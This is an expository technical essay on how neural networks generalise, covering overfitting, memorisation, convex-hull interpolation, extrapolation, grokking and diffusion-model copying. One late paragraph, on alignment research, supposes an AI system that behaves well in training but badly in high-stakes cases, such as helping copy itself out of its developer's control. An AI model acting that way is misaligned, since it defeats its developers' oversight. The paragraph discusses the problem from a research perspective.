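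In kernel regression, too, the harm from fitting noise covers the whole range, depending on the kernel, a function that measures the similarity between a query and each training input. The method is equivalent to minimum-norm linear regression on a very long list of features. Mallinar and colleagues calculate that if the variance of the kth feature falls like k^(−α), with α above 1, the test error approaches αs², which exceeds the unavoidable error s² by (α − 1)s². With the Laplace kernel, a common choice, this excess is s²/d for d-dimensional inputs, so fitting the noise does less harm in higher dimensions. With the Gaussian kernel, the variances fall faster than any power of k, and the test error grows without limit.

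The calculation is approximate. In one dimension, interpolation with the Laplace kernel ends up joining neighbouring points with straight lines. This is simplicial interpolation, and its excess is two thirds of s², whereas the formula gives s².

Mallinar and colleagues found that trained networks are tempered. They trained ResNets to an exact fit on two-class image tasks, such as telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, after flipping various shares of the training labels. With more data, the test error levelled off above the best possible level, at a value that rose by about one percentage point for each extra percentage point of flipped labels. The nearest-neighbour rule is equally sensitive to flipped labels, so by this measure the networks limited the damage no better than copying the label of the closest training example would.

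Stopping training early greatly reduced test error. On pictures of the digits 0 and 1, ResNets whose training stopped at the best moment came close to zero test error despite many flipped labels. In a simpler task, where a network had to learn a constant from noisy answers, test error almost reached its minimum early on. It rose once training error fell below the noise level, when the network could improve its fit only by learning the noise. These experiments used datasets of moderate size at most, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether networks overfit benignly on other tasks.

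Smoothness, which the previous section offered as a reason for the second descent, may contribute to the harm here. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) considers functions that fit noisy data exactly and are as smooth as possible, or nearly so, under a range of definitions of smoothness. In any fixed number of dimensions, the error of these functions exceeds the best possible by at least a constant, however much data there is. A smooth function cannot change abruptly, so one that fits a wrong answer is also wrong over a neighbourhood whose size is comparable to the gap between examples. More data shrinks these neighbourhoods but adds more of them. To fit noise with little harm in fixed dimensions, a rule needs sharp spikes, which a preference for smoothness rules out.

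Nearly all proofs that networks can overfit benignly require inputs with more dimensions than there are training examples. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a proof by Kornowski and colleagues for two-layer networks that requires more than roughly n² log n dimensions, where n is the number of examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would be tens of billions of dimensions, but each image has only 3,072 pixel values. *Deep lifts* (2026) gives a newer guarantee for networks that fit partly corrupted labels. Its bound on the error cannot fall below an amount proportional to the share of corrupted labels, which is consistent with tempered overfitting.

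### When memorising an example helps

Even where exact fit is benign, a suitably regularised model does equally well, as Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, point out. Benign overfitting can explain why an exact fit does no harm, but it gives no reason to want one. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a reason. He defines the memorisation score of a training example as

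P(correct on the example, trained with it) − P(correct on the example, trained without it),

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. A typical photograph of a bee scores about 0, because the other bees are enough for the network to recognise it. A photograph with a wrong label scores about 1 if the network fits it. The average score over the training set equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, so a network with perfect training accuracy and 76% test accuracy has an average of about 0.24.

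Feldman observes that classes are mixtures of subgroups, such as different species of birds seen from different angles, and that a few subgroups are common while many are rare. Some subgroups will contribute only one example to a training set of n examples. If such a subgroup makes up about 1/n of all data, memorising its one example improves predictions on others like it. If the example is an outlier that will never recur, memorising it doesn't help. The learner can't tell from a single example which kind it has, so Feldman concludes that it has to memorise both to be accurate.

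Not memorising can add a lot to a learner's error. Feldman considers 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a training set of n = 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup, and each of these that the learner gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses instead of memorising gets 90% of them wrong, which adds about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, to its error.

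This kind of memorising depends on local interpolation, because a stored label is useful only if the learner also applies it to similar inputs. Feldman assumes that the learner does this. The assumption holds for nearest-neighbour rules and, he argues, probably for deep networks. But when a mislabelled example belongs to a well-represented subgroup, the learner can infer the right label from the other members, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

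Measuring memorisation scores directly would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang estimated them by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. An example's score is how much more often networks label it correctly if they were trained on it. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. So the memorised examples were somewhat more useful than average, even though they included outliers and wrong labels.

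In a second, sharper test of the argument, Feldman and Zhang searched CIFAR-100 for memorised training images that each raised accuracy on a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs, covering 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those test images were paired with only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, cut overall test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

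Some of this benefit is an artefact of the many near-duplicates in CIFAR-100. The pairs with an influence above 40 percentage points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of these were different photographs that looked very alike. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and also found support for it.

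A larger network can memorise less on average than a smaller one. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, measured memorisation scores for ResNets with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-100. The average score, which is the gap between training and held-out accuracy, rose up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. By that point training accuracy had almost reached 100%, while held-out accuracy was still improving. On ImageNet, where the networks never fitted the training data perfectly, the average kept rising with size.

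As the networks grew, more examples had scores close to 0 and more had scores close to 1, which the average does not show. Scores rose by at least 0.1 for about 30% of the CIFAR-100 examples and fell by at least 0.1 for 10%. The examples whose scores rose were often ambiguous or wrongly labelled, such as a picture labelled "sunflower" that also shows a bee.

Memorising these examples appears unnecessary. Lukasik and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger network's output probabilities instead of the original labels. The small network memorised less and did better on test images. Of the examples it memorised less, 97% had scores that rise with network size. This fits Feldman's view that memorising a wrong label can be harmful. It doesn't refute his case for memorising rare examples, because the larger network had seen the same training data and could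 pass on what it had learned from the rare examples.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) questions whether Feldman's score measures memorisation. If a network fits every training example, the first probability in the score is 1, so the score only measures how often the network gets an example wrong when it has not trained on it. The paper proposes attaching a random label to each example and measuring how well the network can predict that label, which it cannot do from general patterns. This measure did not correlate with Feldman's score, and the paper concludes that less memorisation and better generalisation are not directly linked. The objection is to calling the score a measure of memorisation, and it does not affect the results of the removal experiments, which measured test accuracy with and without particular examples.

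## Whether test points lie inside the convex hull of the training data

Simplicial interpolation works only inside the convex hull of the training inputs. If networks generalised in this way, test inputs would have to lie inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues argue that they almost never do. Their argument has four steps:

1. Interpolation means predicting at a point inside the convex hull of the training data.
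2. In high dimension, which for them means more than about 100 variables, a new point almost never lies in that hull.
3. Networks still predict well on new high-dimensional inputs.
4. So interpolation in this sense does not explain why networks generalise.

The first step is a definition and nobody disputes the third, so the argument depends on the second, which is a claim about geometry.

### How many points it takes to enclose a new one

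Balestriero and colleagues base the second step on a theorem that Bárány and Füredi published in 1988 about N points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that no point lies in the convex hull of the others tends to 1 if N is slightly below 2^(d/2), and to 0 if N is above 2^(d/2) by a little more than a factor of d^(3/4). For d = 100, 2^(d/2) is about 10¹⁵, so among a trillion random points, almost certainly none lies in the hull of the others.

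Balestriero and colleagues state the theorem differently, as the chance that one new point falls in the hull of N existing points, which they say switches from 0 to 1 at N = 2^(d/2)/d, or about 10¹³ for d = 100. The theorem supports the 0 below this threshold but not the 1 above it. Zhao, Tong and Huang (2024), in *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples*, use an identity of Efron's that shows why. The chance that a new point falls outside equals the expected share of corners among all N + 1 points, because each was equally likely to come last. If all the points are corners, the new one is outside. But a single point inside the hull is enough to violate the theorem's condition, and the share of corners, and therefore the chance of falling outside, can still be almost 1.

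Enclosing most new points in the convex hull takes far more data. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, credit Pivovarov with the threshold for the ball, about d^(d/2) points, or 10¹⁰⁰ for d = 100. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, give a threshold of roughly e^(d/2) points for Gaussian data, or about 5 × 10²¹ for d = 100.

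The Gaussian case shows where such numbers come from. In 100 dimensions, a typical point drawn from a standard Gaussian is about 10 units from the centre. A plane through this new point, at right angles to the line from the centre, divides the space in two. If no training point lies beyond the plane, the whole hull is on the near side and the new point is outside it. A training point lies beyond the plane only if its coordinate along that line exceeds 10. This coordinate is a standard normal variable, so the probability is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, and almost certainly none of a million training points would lie beyond the plane.

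Photographs do not fill a ball and may lie near a manifold of few dimensions, but that alone does not mean that far fewer training points are needed for their convex hull to contain a new photograph. Balestriero and colleagues drew artificial data from a one-dimensional curve that bends through more and more dimensions, and the number of points needed still grew exponentially. When the data filled a flat four-dimensional subspace, the number stayed the same however many dimensions the surrounding space had. The relevant dimension is therefore that of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. For a parabola it is 2, although the curve has only one dimension.

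Ord calls a prediction outside the convex hull an extrapolation if it stays within the flat subspace that the training points span, and a hyperpolation if it leaves that subspace. When there are fewer training points than dimensions, the points cannot span the whole space, so predictions for new inputs will usually be hyperpolations.

### Photographs and learned features

*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) uses a linear-programming solver to check whether a point z is in the hull. The solver either finds weights that make z a convex combination of the training points or proves that none exist. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) instead searches for a plane with z on one side and all the training points on the other. Such a plane exists exactly when z is outside the hull.

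A plane that separates a new image from the training images corresponds to a weighted sum of the pixel values, with positive or negative weights, that is higher for the new image than for any training image. The new image is outside the convex hull if even one such sum exists. With thousands of pixels, there are so many possible weightings that at least one almost certainly gives the new image the highest sum.

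Balestriero and colleagues measured the share of test images that fall inside the convex hull of the training images for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They represented each image by either a patch from its centre or a shrunken copy of the whole image. The share fell exponentially as the number of pixel values grew, and it became negligible well before the patches reached full size.

They repeated the test on the 512 features that a ResNet trained on ImageNet computes from each image. With 10 randomly chosen features, at least 90% of the test images were inside the hull in all three datasets. With 30 features, the share was 14% for MNIST, 1% for ImageNet and 0% for CIFAR-10. Dropping features can move a point into the hull but never out of it, so the shares for all 512 features can't be higher than these. An untrained ResNet gave similar results, except that fewer MNIST images were inside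 the hull, so training did little to bring test images into it.

Yousefzadeh used complete images and found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the hull. The same was true after a wavelet transform, which describes an image by its patterns at different scales, and in two late layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 4,096 and 64 dimensions.

Yousefzadeh measured how far each test image lies outside the convex hull by finding the closest weighted average of the training images. Only a few training images get non-zero weights, 26 in one example. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) reports that the distances for CIFAR-10 range from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter, and calls the extrapolation relatively modest.

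However, the distances to the hull look small next to the diameter because the diameter is so large. It is 13,621 in units of pixel brightness, close to the 14,134 between a pure black image and a pure white one. The average distance between two training images is 4,838, and the farthest test image is about 3,500 from the hull, nearly three quarters of that average. Still, when Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values at random, the distances to the hull became orders of magnitude larger, so real test images are much closer to it than images without structure would be.

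### The same layer in fewer dimensions

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts these measurements but thinks they were made in the wrong space. He trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and examined the last hidden layer, which has 128 neurons. If the activities of these neurons lie on a curved, low-dimensional surface, a test point can be between training points on the surface and still be outside their convex hull, as on the parabola.

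To flatten the surface, he trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. He replaced the 128 activities with their reconstructions and checked whether the original network still classified test images as well as before. It did with eight numbers in the narrow layer, and sometimes with four. In these compressed spaces, nearly all test samples lay in the convex hull of the training samples.

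The two sides' results are easier to compare when listed by dimension:

| Space | Dimensions | Test samples inside the hull | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed last layer | 2 to 8 | nearly all | Bonnasse-Gahot |
| Selected features, trained ResNet | 10 | 90–95% | Balestriero and colleagues |
| Compressed last layer | 16 | about half | Bonnasse-Gahot |
| Selected features, trained ResNet | 20 | 21–52% | Balestriero and colleagues |
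| Selected features, trained ResNet | 30 | 0–14% | Balestriero and colleagues |
| Late ResNet layer | 64 | none | Yousefzadeh |
| Pixels | 784 or 3,072 | none | Yousefzadeh |

The results are consistent, since the share of test points inside the convex hull falls steadily as the number of dimensions rises, across studies and networks. Random Gaussian points would behave similarly. Consider the plane through a typical new Gaussian point, perpendicular to the line from the distribution's centre to that point. With 50,000 training points, the expected number beyond this plane drops below one at about 17 dimensions. With a million, this happens at about 23 dimensions, so twenty times as much data offsets only six more dimensions.

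The disagreement is therefore over which space matters. Bonnasse-Gahot's substitution test shows that a few numbers carry enough information for the network's decision, but this is partly a consequence of the task. The network chooses among ten classes by comparing ten weighted sums of the 128 activities. Only the differences between the sums affect the choice, so nine numbers are always enough, however complicated the images are. His result describes the last step of classification, after the earlier layers have turned the image into those activities, and doesn't explain how those layers handle a new photograph.

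His second finding doesn't depend on choosing the right number of dimensions. In the 16-dimensional space, where about half of the test samples were inside the hull, he tested whether being inside the hull or the distance to the nearest training sample better predicted if the network would classify a sample correctly. Distance was the better predictor, and the effect of being inside was unreliable across networks and datasets. Accuracy also fell with distance in the original 128-dimensional layer, more strongly in better networks. The main exceptions were the fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly.

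This is good evidence that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy. It is weaker evidence that being near the training samples causes an image to be classified correctly, because the distances are measured in a layer where training has grouped images into one cluster per class. An image that the network cannot clearly assign to one class will tend to land between clusters, far from the training samples, and is also likely to get the wrong label.

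### Far away inside, close by outside

The pixel-by-pixel average of two training photographs of different faces is in the convex hull by definition, but it looks like a double exposure, with two noses and four eyes. Such an average can also be far from real data. The average of two CIFAR-10 images that are 4,838 apart is 2,419 from each, while the closest two training images are 701 apart.

Suppose the training photograph with the highest total brightness is altered by raising every pixel value below the maximum by one level. The new photograph is outside the hull, because no weighted average of training images can be brighter than the brightest of them. For a CIFAR-10 image, the change is imperceptible, with a Euclidean distance of at most about 55. The hull criterion classes this photograph as extrapolation and a double exposure made by averaging two training photographs as interpolation,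 although the brightened photograph should be easier for any sensible classifier to label.

Yousefzadeh and Mollick in effect made this comparison on a large scale by replacing each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point on the hull. A convolutional network's accuracy fell from above 90% on the original images, which lie outside the hull, to 33% on the replacements, which belong to it. They conclude that the part of an image outside the hull carries information the network needs. The replacements are blends of training images, often too vague for a person to recognise.

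The same problem arises with a single variable, where the hull is the interval between the smallest and largest training inputs. *PINNferring the Hubble Function with Uncertainties* (2024) describes networks trained on data from times 0 to 2 and 7 to 8. Their predictions agreed poorly with the true solution between times 2 and 7, even though that whole gap is inside the hull.

For data with few variables, whether a test point lies inside the hull is still somewhat informative about how accurately it will be classified. Barbiero and colleagues compared test points inside and outside the hull across 109 datasets, many of them much smaller than image collections, using three classifiers that are not neural networks. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.82 inside and 0.78 outside for logistic regression, 0.85 and 0.76 for a support vector machine, and 0.88 and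 0.82 for a random forest. But points inside a hull also tend to be closer to the training data, and this comparison does not separate the effect of being inside from the effect of being close.

The convex hull is too strict a test for unfamiliar inputs in high dimensions. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) notes that it would mark most points as out of distribution, or unlike the training data. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) accordingly does not treat every point outside the hull as out of distribution. Engineers may restrict an optimisation search to the hull so that a learned model stays reliable, and *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes an enlarged hull as an alternative.

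The hull criterion measures whether a new input goes beyond the training data in at least one direction, and the result depends mostly on the number of dimensions and the number of points. Finding test images outside the hull rules out the idea that image classifiers work by averaging training images that surround the test image in pixel space. It does not rule out reliance on nearby examples, since the nearest-neighbour rule works outside the hull as readily as inside it. François Chollet, who wrote *Deep Learning with Python*, prefers to judge interpolation along the data manifold. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) thinks both accounts are probably right, with most predictions falling outside the hull but close to interpolation on the manifold.

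## Interpolation along the data manifold, and behaviour beyond the data

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet argues that networks generalise because training bends a smooth function until it approximates the data manifold. The network can then process a new input by relating it to nearby training examples on that surface. This explanation does not require test points to lie in the convex hull of the training data. Chollet compares training to uncrumpling a ball of paper. Distant parts of the sheet can touch inside the ball, and flattening the sheet separates them, so that nearby points are similar again.

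This explanation also implies a limit to how far networks can generalise. Chollet advises readers never to expect more from a network than "crude interpolation between its training samples". *Fundamentals of machine learning*, Manning's summary of the chapter, states that networks can only make sense of inputs very close to ones they have seen.

Hasson and colleagues accept the limit but think that enough data makes it much less important. One of their examples is FaceNet, a network that turns a face photograph of 145,200 pixel values into a list of 128 numbers. Training moves the lists for photographs of the same person closer together and the lists for different people further apart. After training on 200 million photographs of 8 million people, the network could also recognise people not in the training set, and it reached 95–99% accuracy on common benchmarks. Hasson and colleagues attribute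 this to the density of the training faces, so that the network only has to interpolate. They expect the same network to do worse on East Asian faces if its training set contains only Western ones.

### What would count against the thesis

A smooth surface can pass through any finite set of points, so whenever a network gets a new input right, someone can draw a manifold through that input and the training data and call the answer an interpolation. To test the claim that networks generalise by interpolating, researchers have to choose a manifold, or at least a measure of distance, before they know which answers are right. The claim then predicts that errors rise with distance from the training data, and that leaving out one region of the data reduces accuracy mainly in that region. A network that kept answering correctly far from all its training data would be evidence against the claim.

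Bonnasse-Gahot tested the first prediction and found that errors rose with distance, though he measured distance in a layer where training had already grouped the data by class. His method for finding the manifold has some independent support. It recovered the right number of dimensions on artificial data where that number was known, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the better networks needed fewer dimensions.

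An exercise in *Deep Learning with Python*, which the book uses to make a point about spurious correlations, attaches 784 pixels of random noise to every MNIST image. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the noise alone puts any two images about 11 units apart. No image has a close neighbour, and the data no longer lie near a low-dimensional surface. Yet accuracy on held-out digits is only about one percentage point lower than with 784 blank pixels. Any manifold the network interpolates along therefore can't be that of the raw data. The network has to learn which directions to ignore, and the interpolation thesis does not explain how it does so.

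When Zhang and colleagues trained Inception until it fitted every training label in CIFAR-10, it still classified 86% of the test photographs correctly. This is hard to reconcile with Chollet's description of training, in which the network approximates the manifold at some intermediate point but, if trained for long enough, ends up purely memorising and does not generalise at all.

### Straight lines beyond the data

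The thesis predicts that networks fail away from their data, but it doesn't predict what their answers will look like. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked this out for fully connected networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With one hidden layer, the network is

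f(x) = Σ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ).

Suppose we move away from the origin in a fixed direction v, so that x = tv with t increasing. The expression inside each unit becomes t(wⱼ · v) + bⱼ, which changes sign at most once. Once t is large enough, every unit stays either on or off, and f is a straight line in t.

This argument doesn't establish how far out the straight line begins. Xu and colleagues proved that in extremely wide networks of this kind, the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t. In their experiments with networks of many depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range. A network trained on the parabola between x = −2 and x = 2 might continue past x = 2 with the curve's slope there, which is 4. It would then predict 36 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

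The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is straight along every ray from the origin. They also extrapolated linear functions well if the training data covered every direction from the origin. In theory, 2d examples are enough for a linear function of d inputs, if they lie on d perpendicular axes with one on each side of the origin. When some inputs were always positive in training, or one never varied, the errors were much larger, because the data did not constrain the network in the missing directions. Xu and colleagues compare this to a photograph collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

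Changing the type of unit changes which functions a network can extrapolate. Two-layer networks whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

Networks for graph problems can extrapolate more complicated rules. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like towns joined by roads. A classic algorithm finds shortest paths by repeating the update

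distance(u) = minimum over neighbours v of [distance(v) + length(v, u)].

A graph neural network applies one small network to every pair of neighbours and combines the results. If its designers have it take the minimum of those results, the small network only has to learn addition, which is linear, to find shortest paths. Xu and colleagues found that such networks predicted shortest paths well on graphs whose sizes, structures and edge lengths did not occur in training. Networks that used sums instead of minimums extrapolated badly, although the choice mattered much less on graphs like the training ones.

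These results contradict Manning's summary, because a network can be right far from its data if its architecture contains the nonlinear part of the rule. They are compatible with a weaker claim of Chollet's, that everything a network contains comes from its training data and the assumptions built into its architecture.

### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues found a different pattern in image and text networks in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards a fixed value, often close to the best constant, which is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. With squared error, the best constant is the average training answer. For an ordinary classifier, it is the share of each class in the training set.

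The experiments covered eight datasets, with test inputs such as noisy photographs and sketches of familiar objects. For each collection of test inputs, Kang and colleagues trained a small separate model to distinguish those inputs from the training data. The more easily this model distinguished them, the closer the main network's predictions were to the best constant.

They traced the drift to the later layers, whose weights respond to only a few directions. Familiar inputs produce activity along those directions. Activity from unfamiliar inputs lies partly outside them, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants bⱼ that each unit adds, which alone produce an output close to the best constant. When a network had to predict both a number and its uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty grew on unfamiliar inputs, as expected if outputs move towards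 the best constant rather than simply shrink.

Xu and colleagues found that outputs keep rising in a straight line away from the data, while Kang and colleagues found that they drift towards a constant, but the two groups moved away from the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the input larger in a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues mostly changed what an image shows or how clearly it shows it, and their theory covers only inputs of limited size. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so the output cannot drift towards a constant as the input grows in a fixed direction.

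The networks did not smoothly continue the pattern in their data in either case. At x = 10, continuing the parabola gives 100, continuing in a straight line at its last slope gives 36, and the best constant for the five original points is 2. Smoothness alone would not determine the value at x = 10, because the polynomial from the first section with c = 1 is also smooth and passes through all five points, but gives 95,140.

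The drift can be useful if the best constant is a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each choice in a task with ten classes, where a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer −4 and abstaining 0. The best constant is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right label in its training data. However, the drift does not always occur. Adversarial examples are among the exceptions, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify when to expect it.

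### An exact rule learned from examples

Modular arithmetic is a harder case for the manifold thesis because it follows an exact rule. To add modulo 113, we add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small Transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all its training pairs right while failing on the rest. Thousands of epochs later, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking.

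Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the trained network and found a trigonometric algorithm:

1. The network represents a number a by cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113) for a few whole numbers k. For each k, this places the 113 numbers around a circle.
2. It combines the values for a and b using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which amounts to adding two angles.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over the values of k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

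With a single frequency k, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network used five frequencies, and no wrong answer scores close to 1 on all of them. Removing these five ruined the network's answers, while removing the others did no harm.

The algorithm developed gradually, while accuracy on held-out pairs was still poor. Weight decay is a likely reason, because the trigonometric solution needs smaller parameters than a table of memorised answers. The abrupt rise in accuracy came as the network lost the memorised answers.

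The network fits its training data exactly both before and after it generalises, so exact fit cannot explain the change. Interpolation within the convex hull of the training data cannot explain it either. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, in effect a list of 113 entries with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. No pair of such lists is a weighted average of other pairs, so every held-out pair lies outside the hull. A nearest-neighbour rule would get every held-out pair wrong, because the training pairs closest to (a, b) share only one of its two numbers and so have a different answer from (a, b).

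The remaining possibility is interpolation along a manifold. Initially there is nothing between one symbol and the next. Once the network has placed the numbers on circles, a held-out pair has training pairs around it, and the angle that represents the answer changes smoothly from one pair to another. The network generalises because it found a representation in which the rule is a rotation. It computes the answer by adding angles, not by averaging the answers of neighbouring pairs, so although we can call this interpolation on a learned manifold, the label explains little. The experiment does not test extrapolation to new numbers, since the network has no symbol for 113 or anything larger.

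Grokking also weakens one of Chollet's arguments. *Deep Learning with Python* reports that a Transformer trained on written sums such as 4357 + 8936 becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes. Chollet attributes these mistakes to the network being a chain of continuous geometric transformations, which suits perception but not discrete steps such as carrying a digit. But a rotation is also a continuous geometric transformation, and it computes a modular sum exactly, so some discrete rules have a continuous form that networks can learn.

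### Whether interpolation rules out solving new problems

In *The limitations of deep learning* (Keras Blog, 2017), Chollet concluded that networks cannot handle new problems because they only interpolate. He put programming and long-term planning "out of reach for deep learning models, no matter how much data" they train on. He was wrong about programming, since language models now write working software from short descriptions. More recently, in *Deep Learning with Python*, he makes the narrower claim that a network whose parameters no longer change can, on its own, only retrieve and blend what it stored during training, and that it fails on anything sufficiently unfamiliar.

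The inference has two gaps. First, a problem can be new as a whole even though all its parts are familiar, and Chollet himself believes that nearly everything new is a recombination of a few old elements. Second, the manifold thesis describes a single pass through a network, but a system can run the network thousands of times and feed each result into the next pass. For example, adding two digits and a carry involves only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, which a lookup table can store. Applying that table column by column adds numbers of any length.

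Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle gives a few examples of how one grid turns into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised solutions should not help. According to the book, developers scaled up basic language models about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but scores on the first version rose only from 0% to about 10%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation. Chollet saw in o3 the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model, and attributed them to the work it does during the test.

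ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* at the March launch that humans could solve all the environments and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

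Whole systems built on neural networks can solve problems that people designed to be unfamiliar. A defender of the interpolation thesis might reply that further training had brought such environments close to the data. That may be true, but the same reply could be given for any score unless someone decides in advance which environments count as far from the data.

The scores do not show what happens in a single pass through the network. Each step of a long chain of reasoning could be an interpolation close to the training data, even if the whole chain reaches a solution that no training example contained. The low scores of basic language models are some evidence that networks do poorly on unfamiliar rules without such a chain, but this evidence is indirect because even these models run the network once for every piece of text they produce.

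### Trained behaviour outside the training data

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, face the same problem with behaviour. A system may behave well throughout training and still behave badly when it first meets a decision with much higher stakes. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that it matters how far, and in what respects, such a case differs from the training data. Its analogy is a network trained to recognise forks with three to five tines. A six-tined fork is unusual in one respect, while a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is unusual in several. Hoping that a system trained as a chatbot would run the world well is more like the second case. The essay proposes training directly on high-stakes decisions, such as whether to help a user copy the system out of its developer's control. It leaves open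 how much this would help, and warns that such training could backfire if it conflicts with what else a highly capable system has learned.

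## Why a diffusion model that fits its objective perfectly copies its training set

A diffusion model's training objective has only one perfect solution, unlike a classifier's, and we can write that solution down without training a model.

### The best denoiser averages training examples

Let the training examples be x₁, …, xₙ. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ turns each example into a Gaussian bump, so the density of the noised training set is

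p̂(y) = (1/n) Σ N(y; xᵢ, σ²),

where N(y; xᵢ, σ²) is the density of a Gaussian centred on xᵢ. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is again the mean of the clean examples that could have produced y. The training set contains only n of them, so this mean is a finite sum:

D(y) = Σ wᵢ(y) xᵢ, with wᵢ(y) = exp(−|y − xᵢ|²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|y − xⱼ|²/2σ²).

The weight wᵢ(y) is the probability that xᵢ produced y, and Bayes' rule gives it directly, since all n examples are equally common. Tweedie's formula then turns the denoiser into the empirical score,

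ŝ(y) = (D(y) − y) / σ².

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so D(y) always lies in the convex hull of the training set. When the noise is heavy, the weights are almost equal, so D(y) interpolates between all the training images and is close to their average.

### How one weight grows to 1

The ratio of two weights is

w₁/w₂ = exp((|y − x₂|² − |y − x₁|²) / 2σ²).

In the first section's example with two data points, reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 raised the nearer point's weight from 73% to 98%. At σ = 0.25, the nearer point would have about 9 million times the weight of the other. Each halving of the noise quadruples the exponent, even if the sample doesn't move.

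The sample's movement speeds up its convergence on a single training example. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this process as positive feedback. If the sample is slightly closer to x₁ than to the other examples, x₁ has the largest weight and pulls hardest, so the next step brings the sample closer to x₁ and raises that weight again. As the noise approaches zero, D(y) becomes the nearest training example and the pull towards it grows without limit, so the sample lands on it.

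We can reach the same conclusion without following the steps. Sampling with the exact score reverses the noising process, so it recovers the distribution the noise was added to. Here that distribution is uniform over the n training examples, so the sampler returns each one with probability 1/n.

Mirafzali and Marinescu plot D(y) during sampling for six training points on a line, arranged in two clusters. D(y) starts near the mean of all six, moves to the mean of one cluster, and only much later settles on a single point. The final sample therefore copies one training point, even though the early outputs blend several.

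### When the weights lock on

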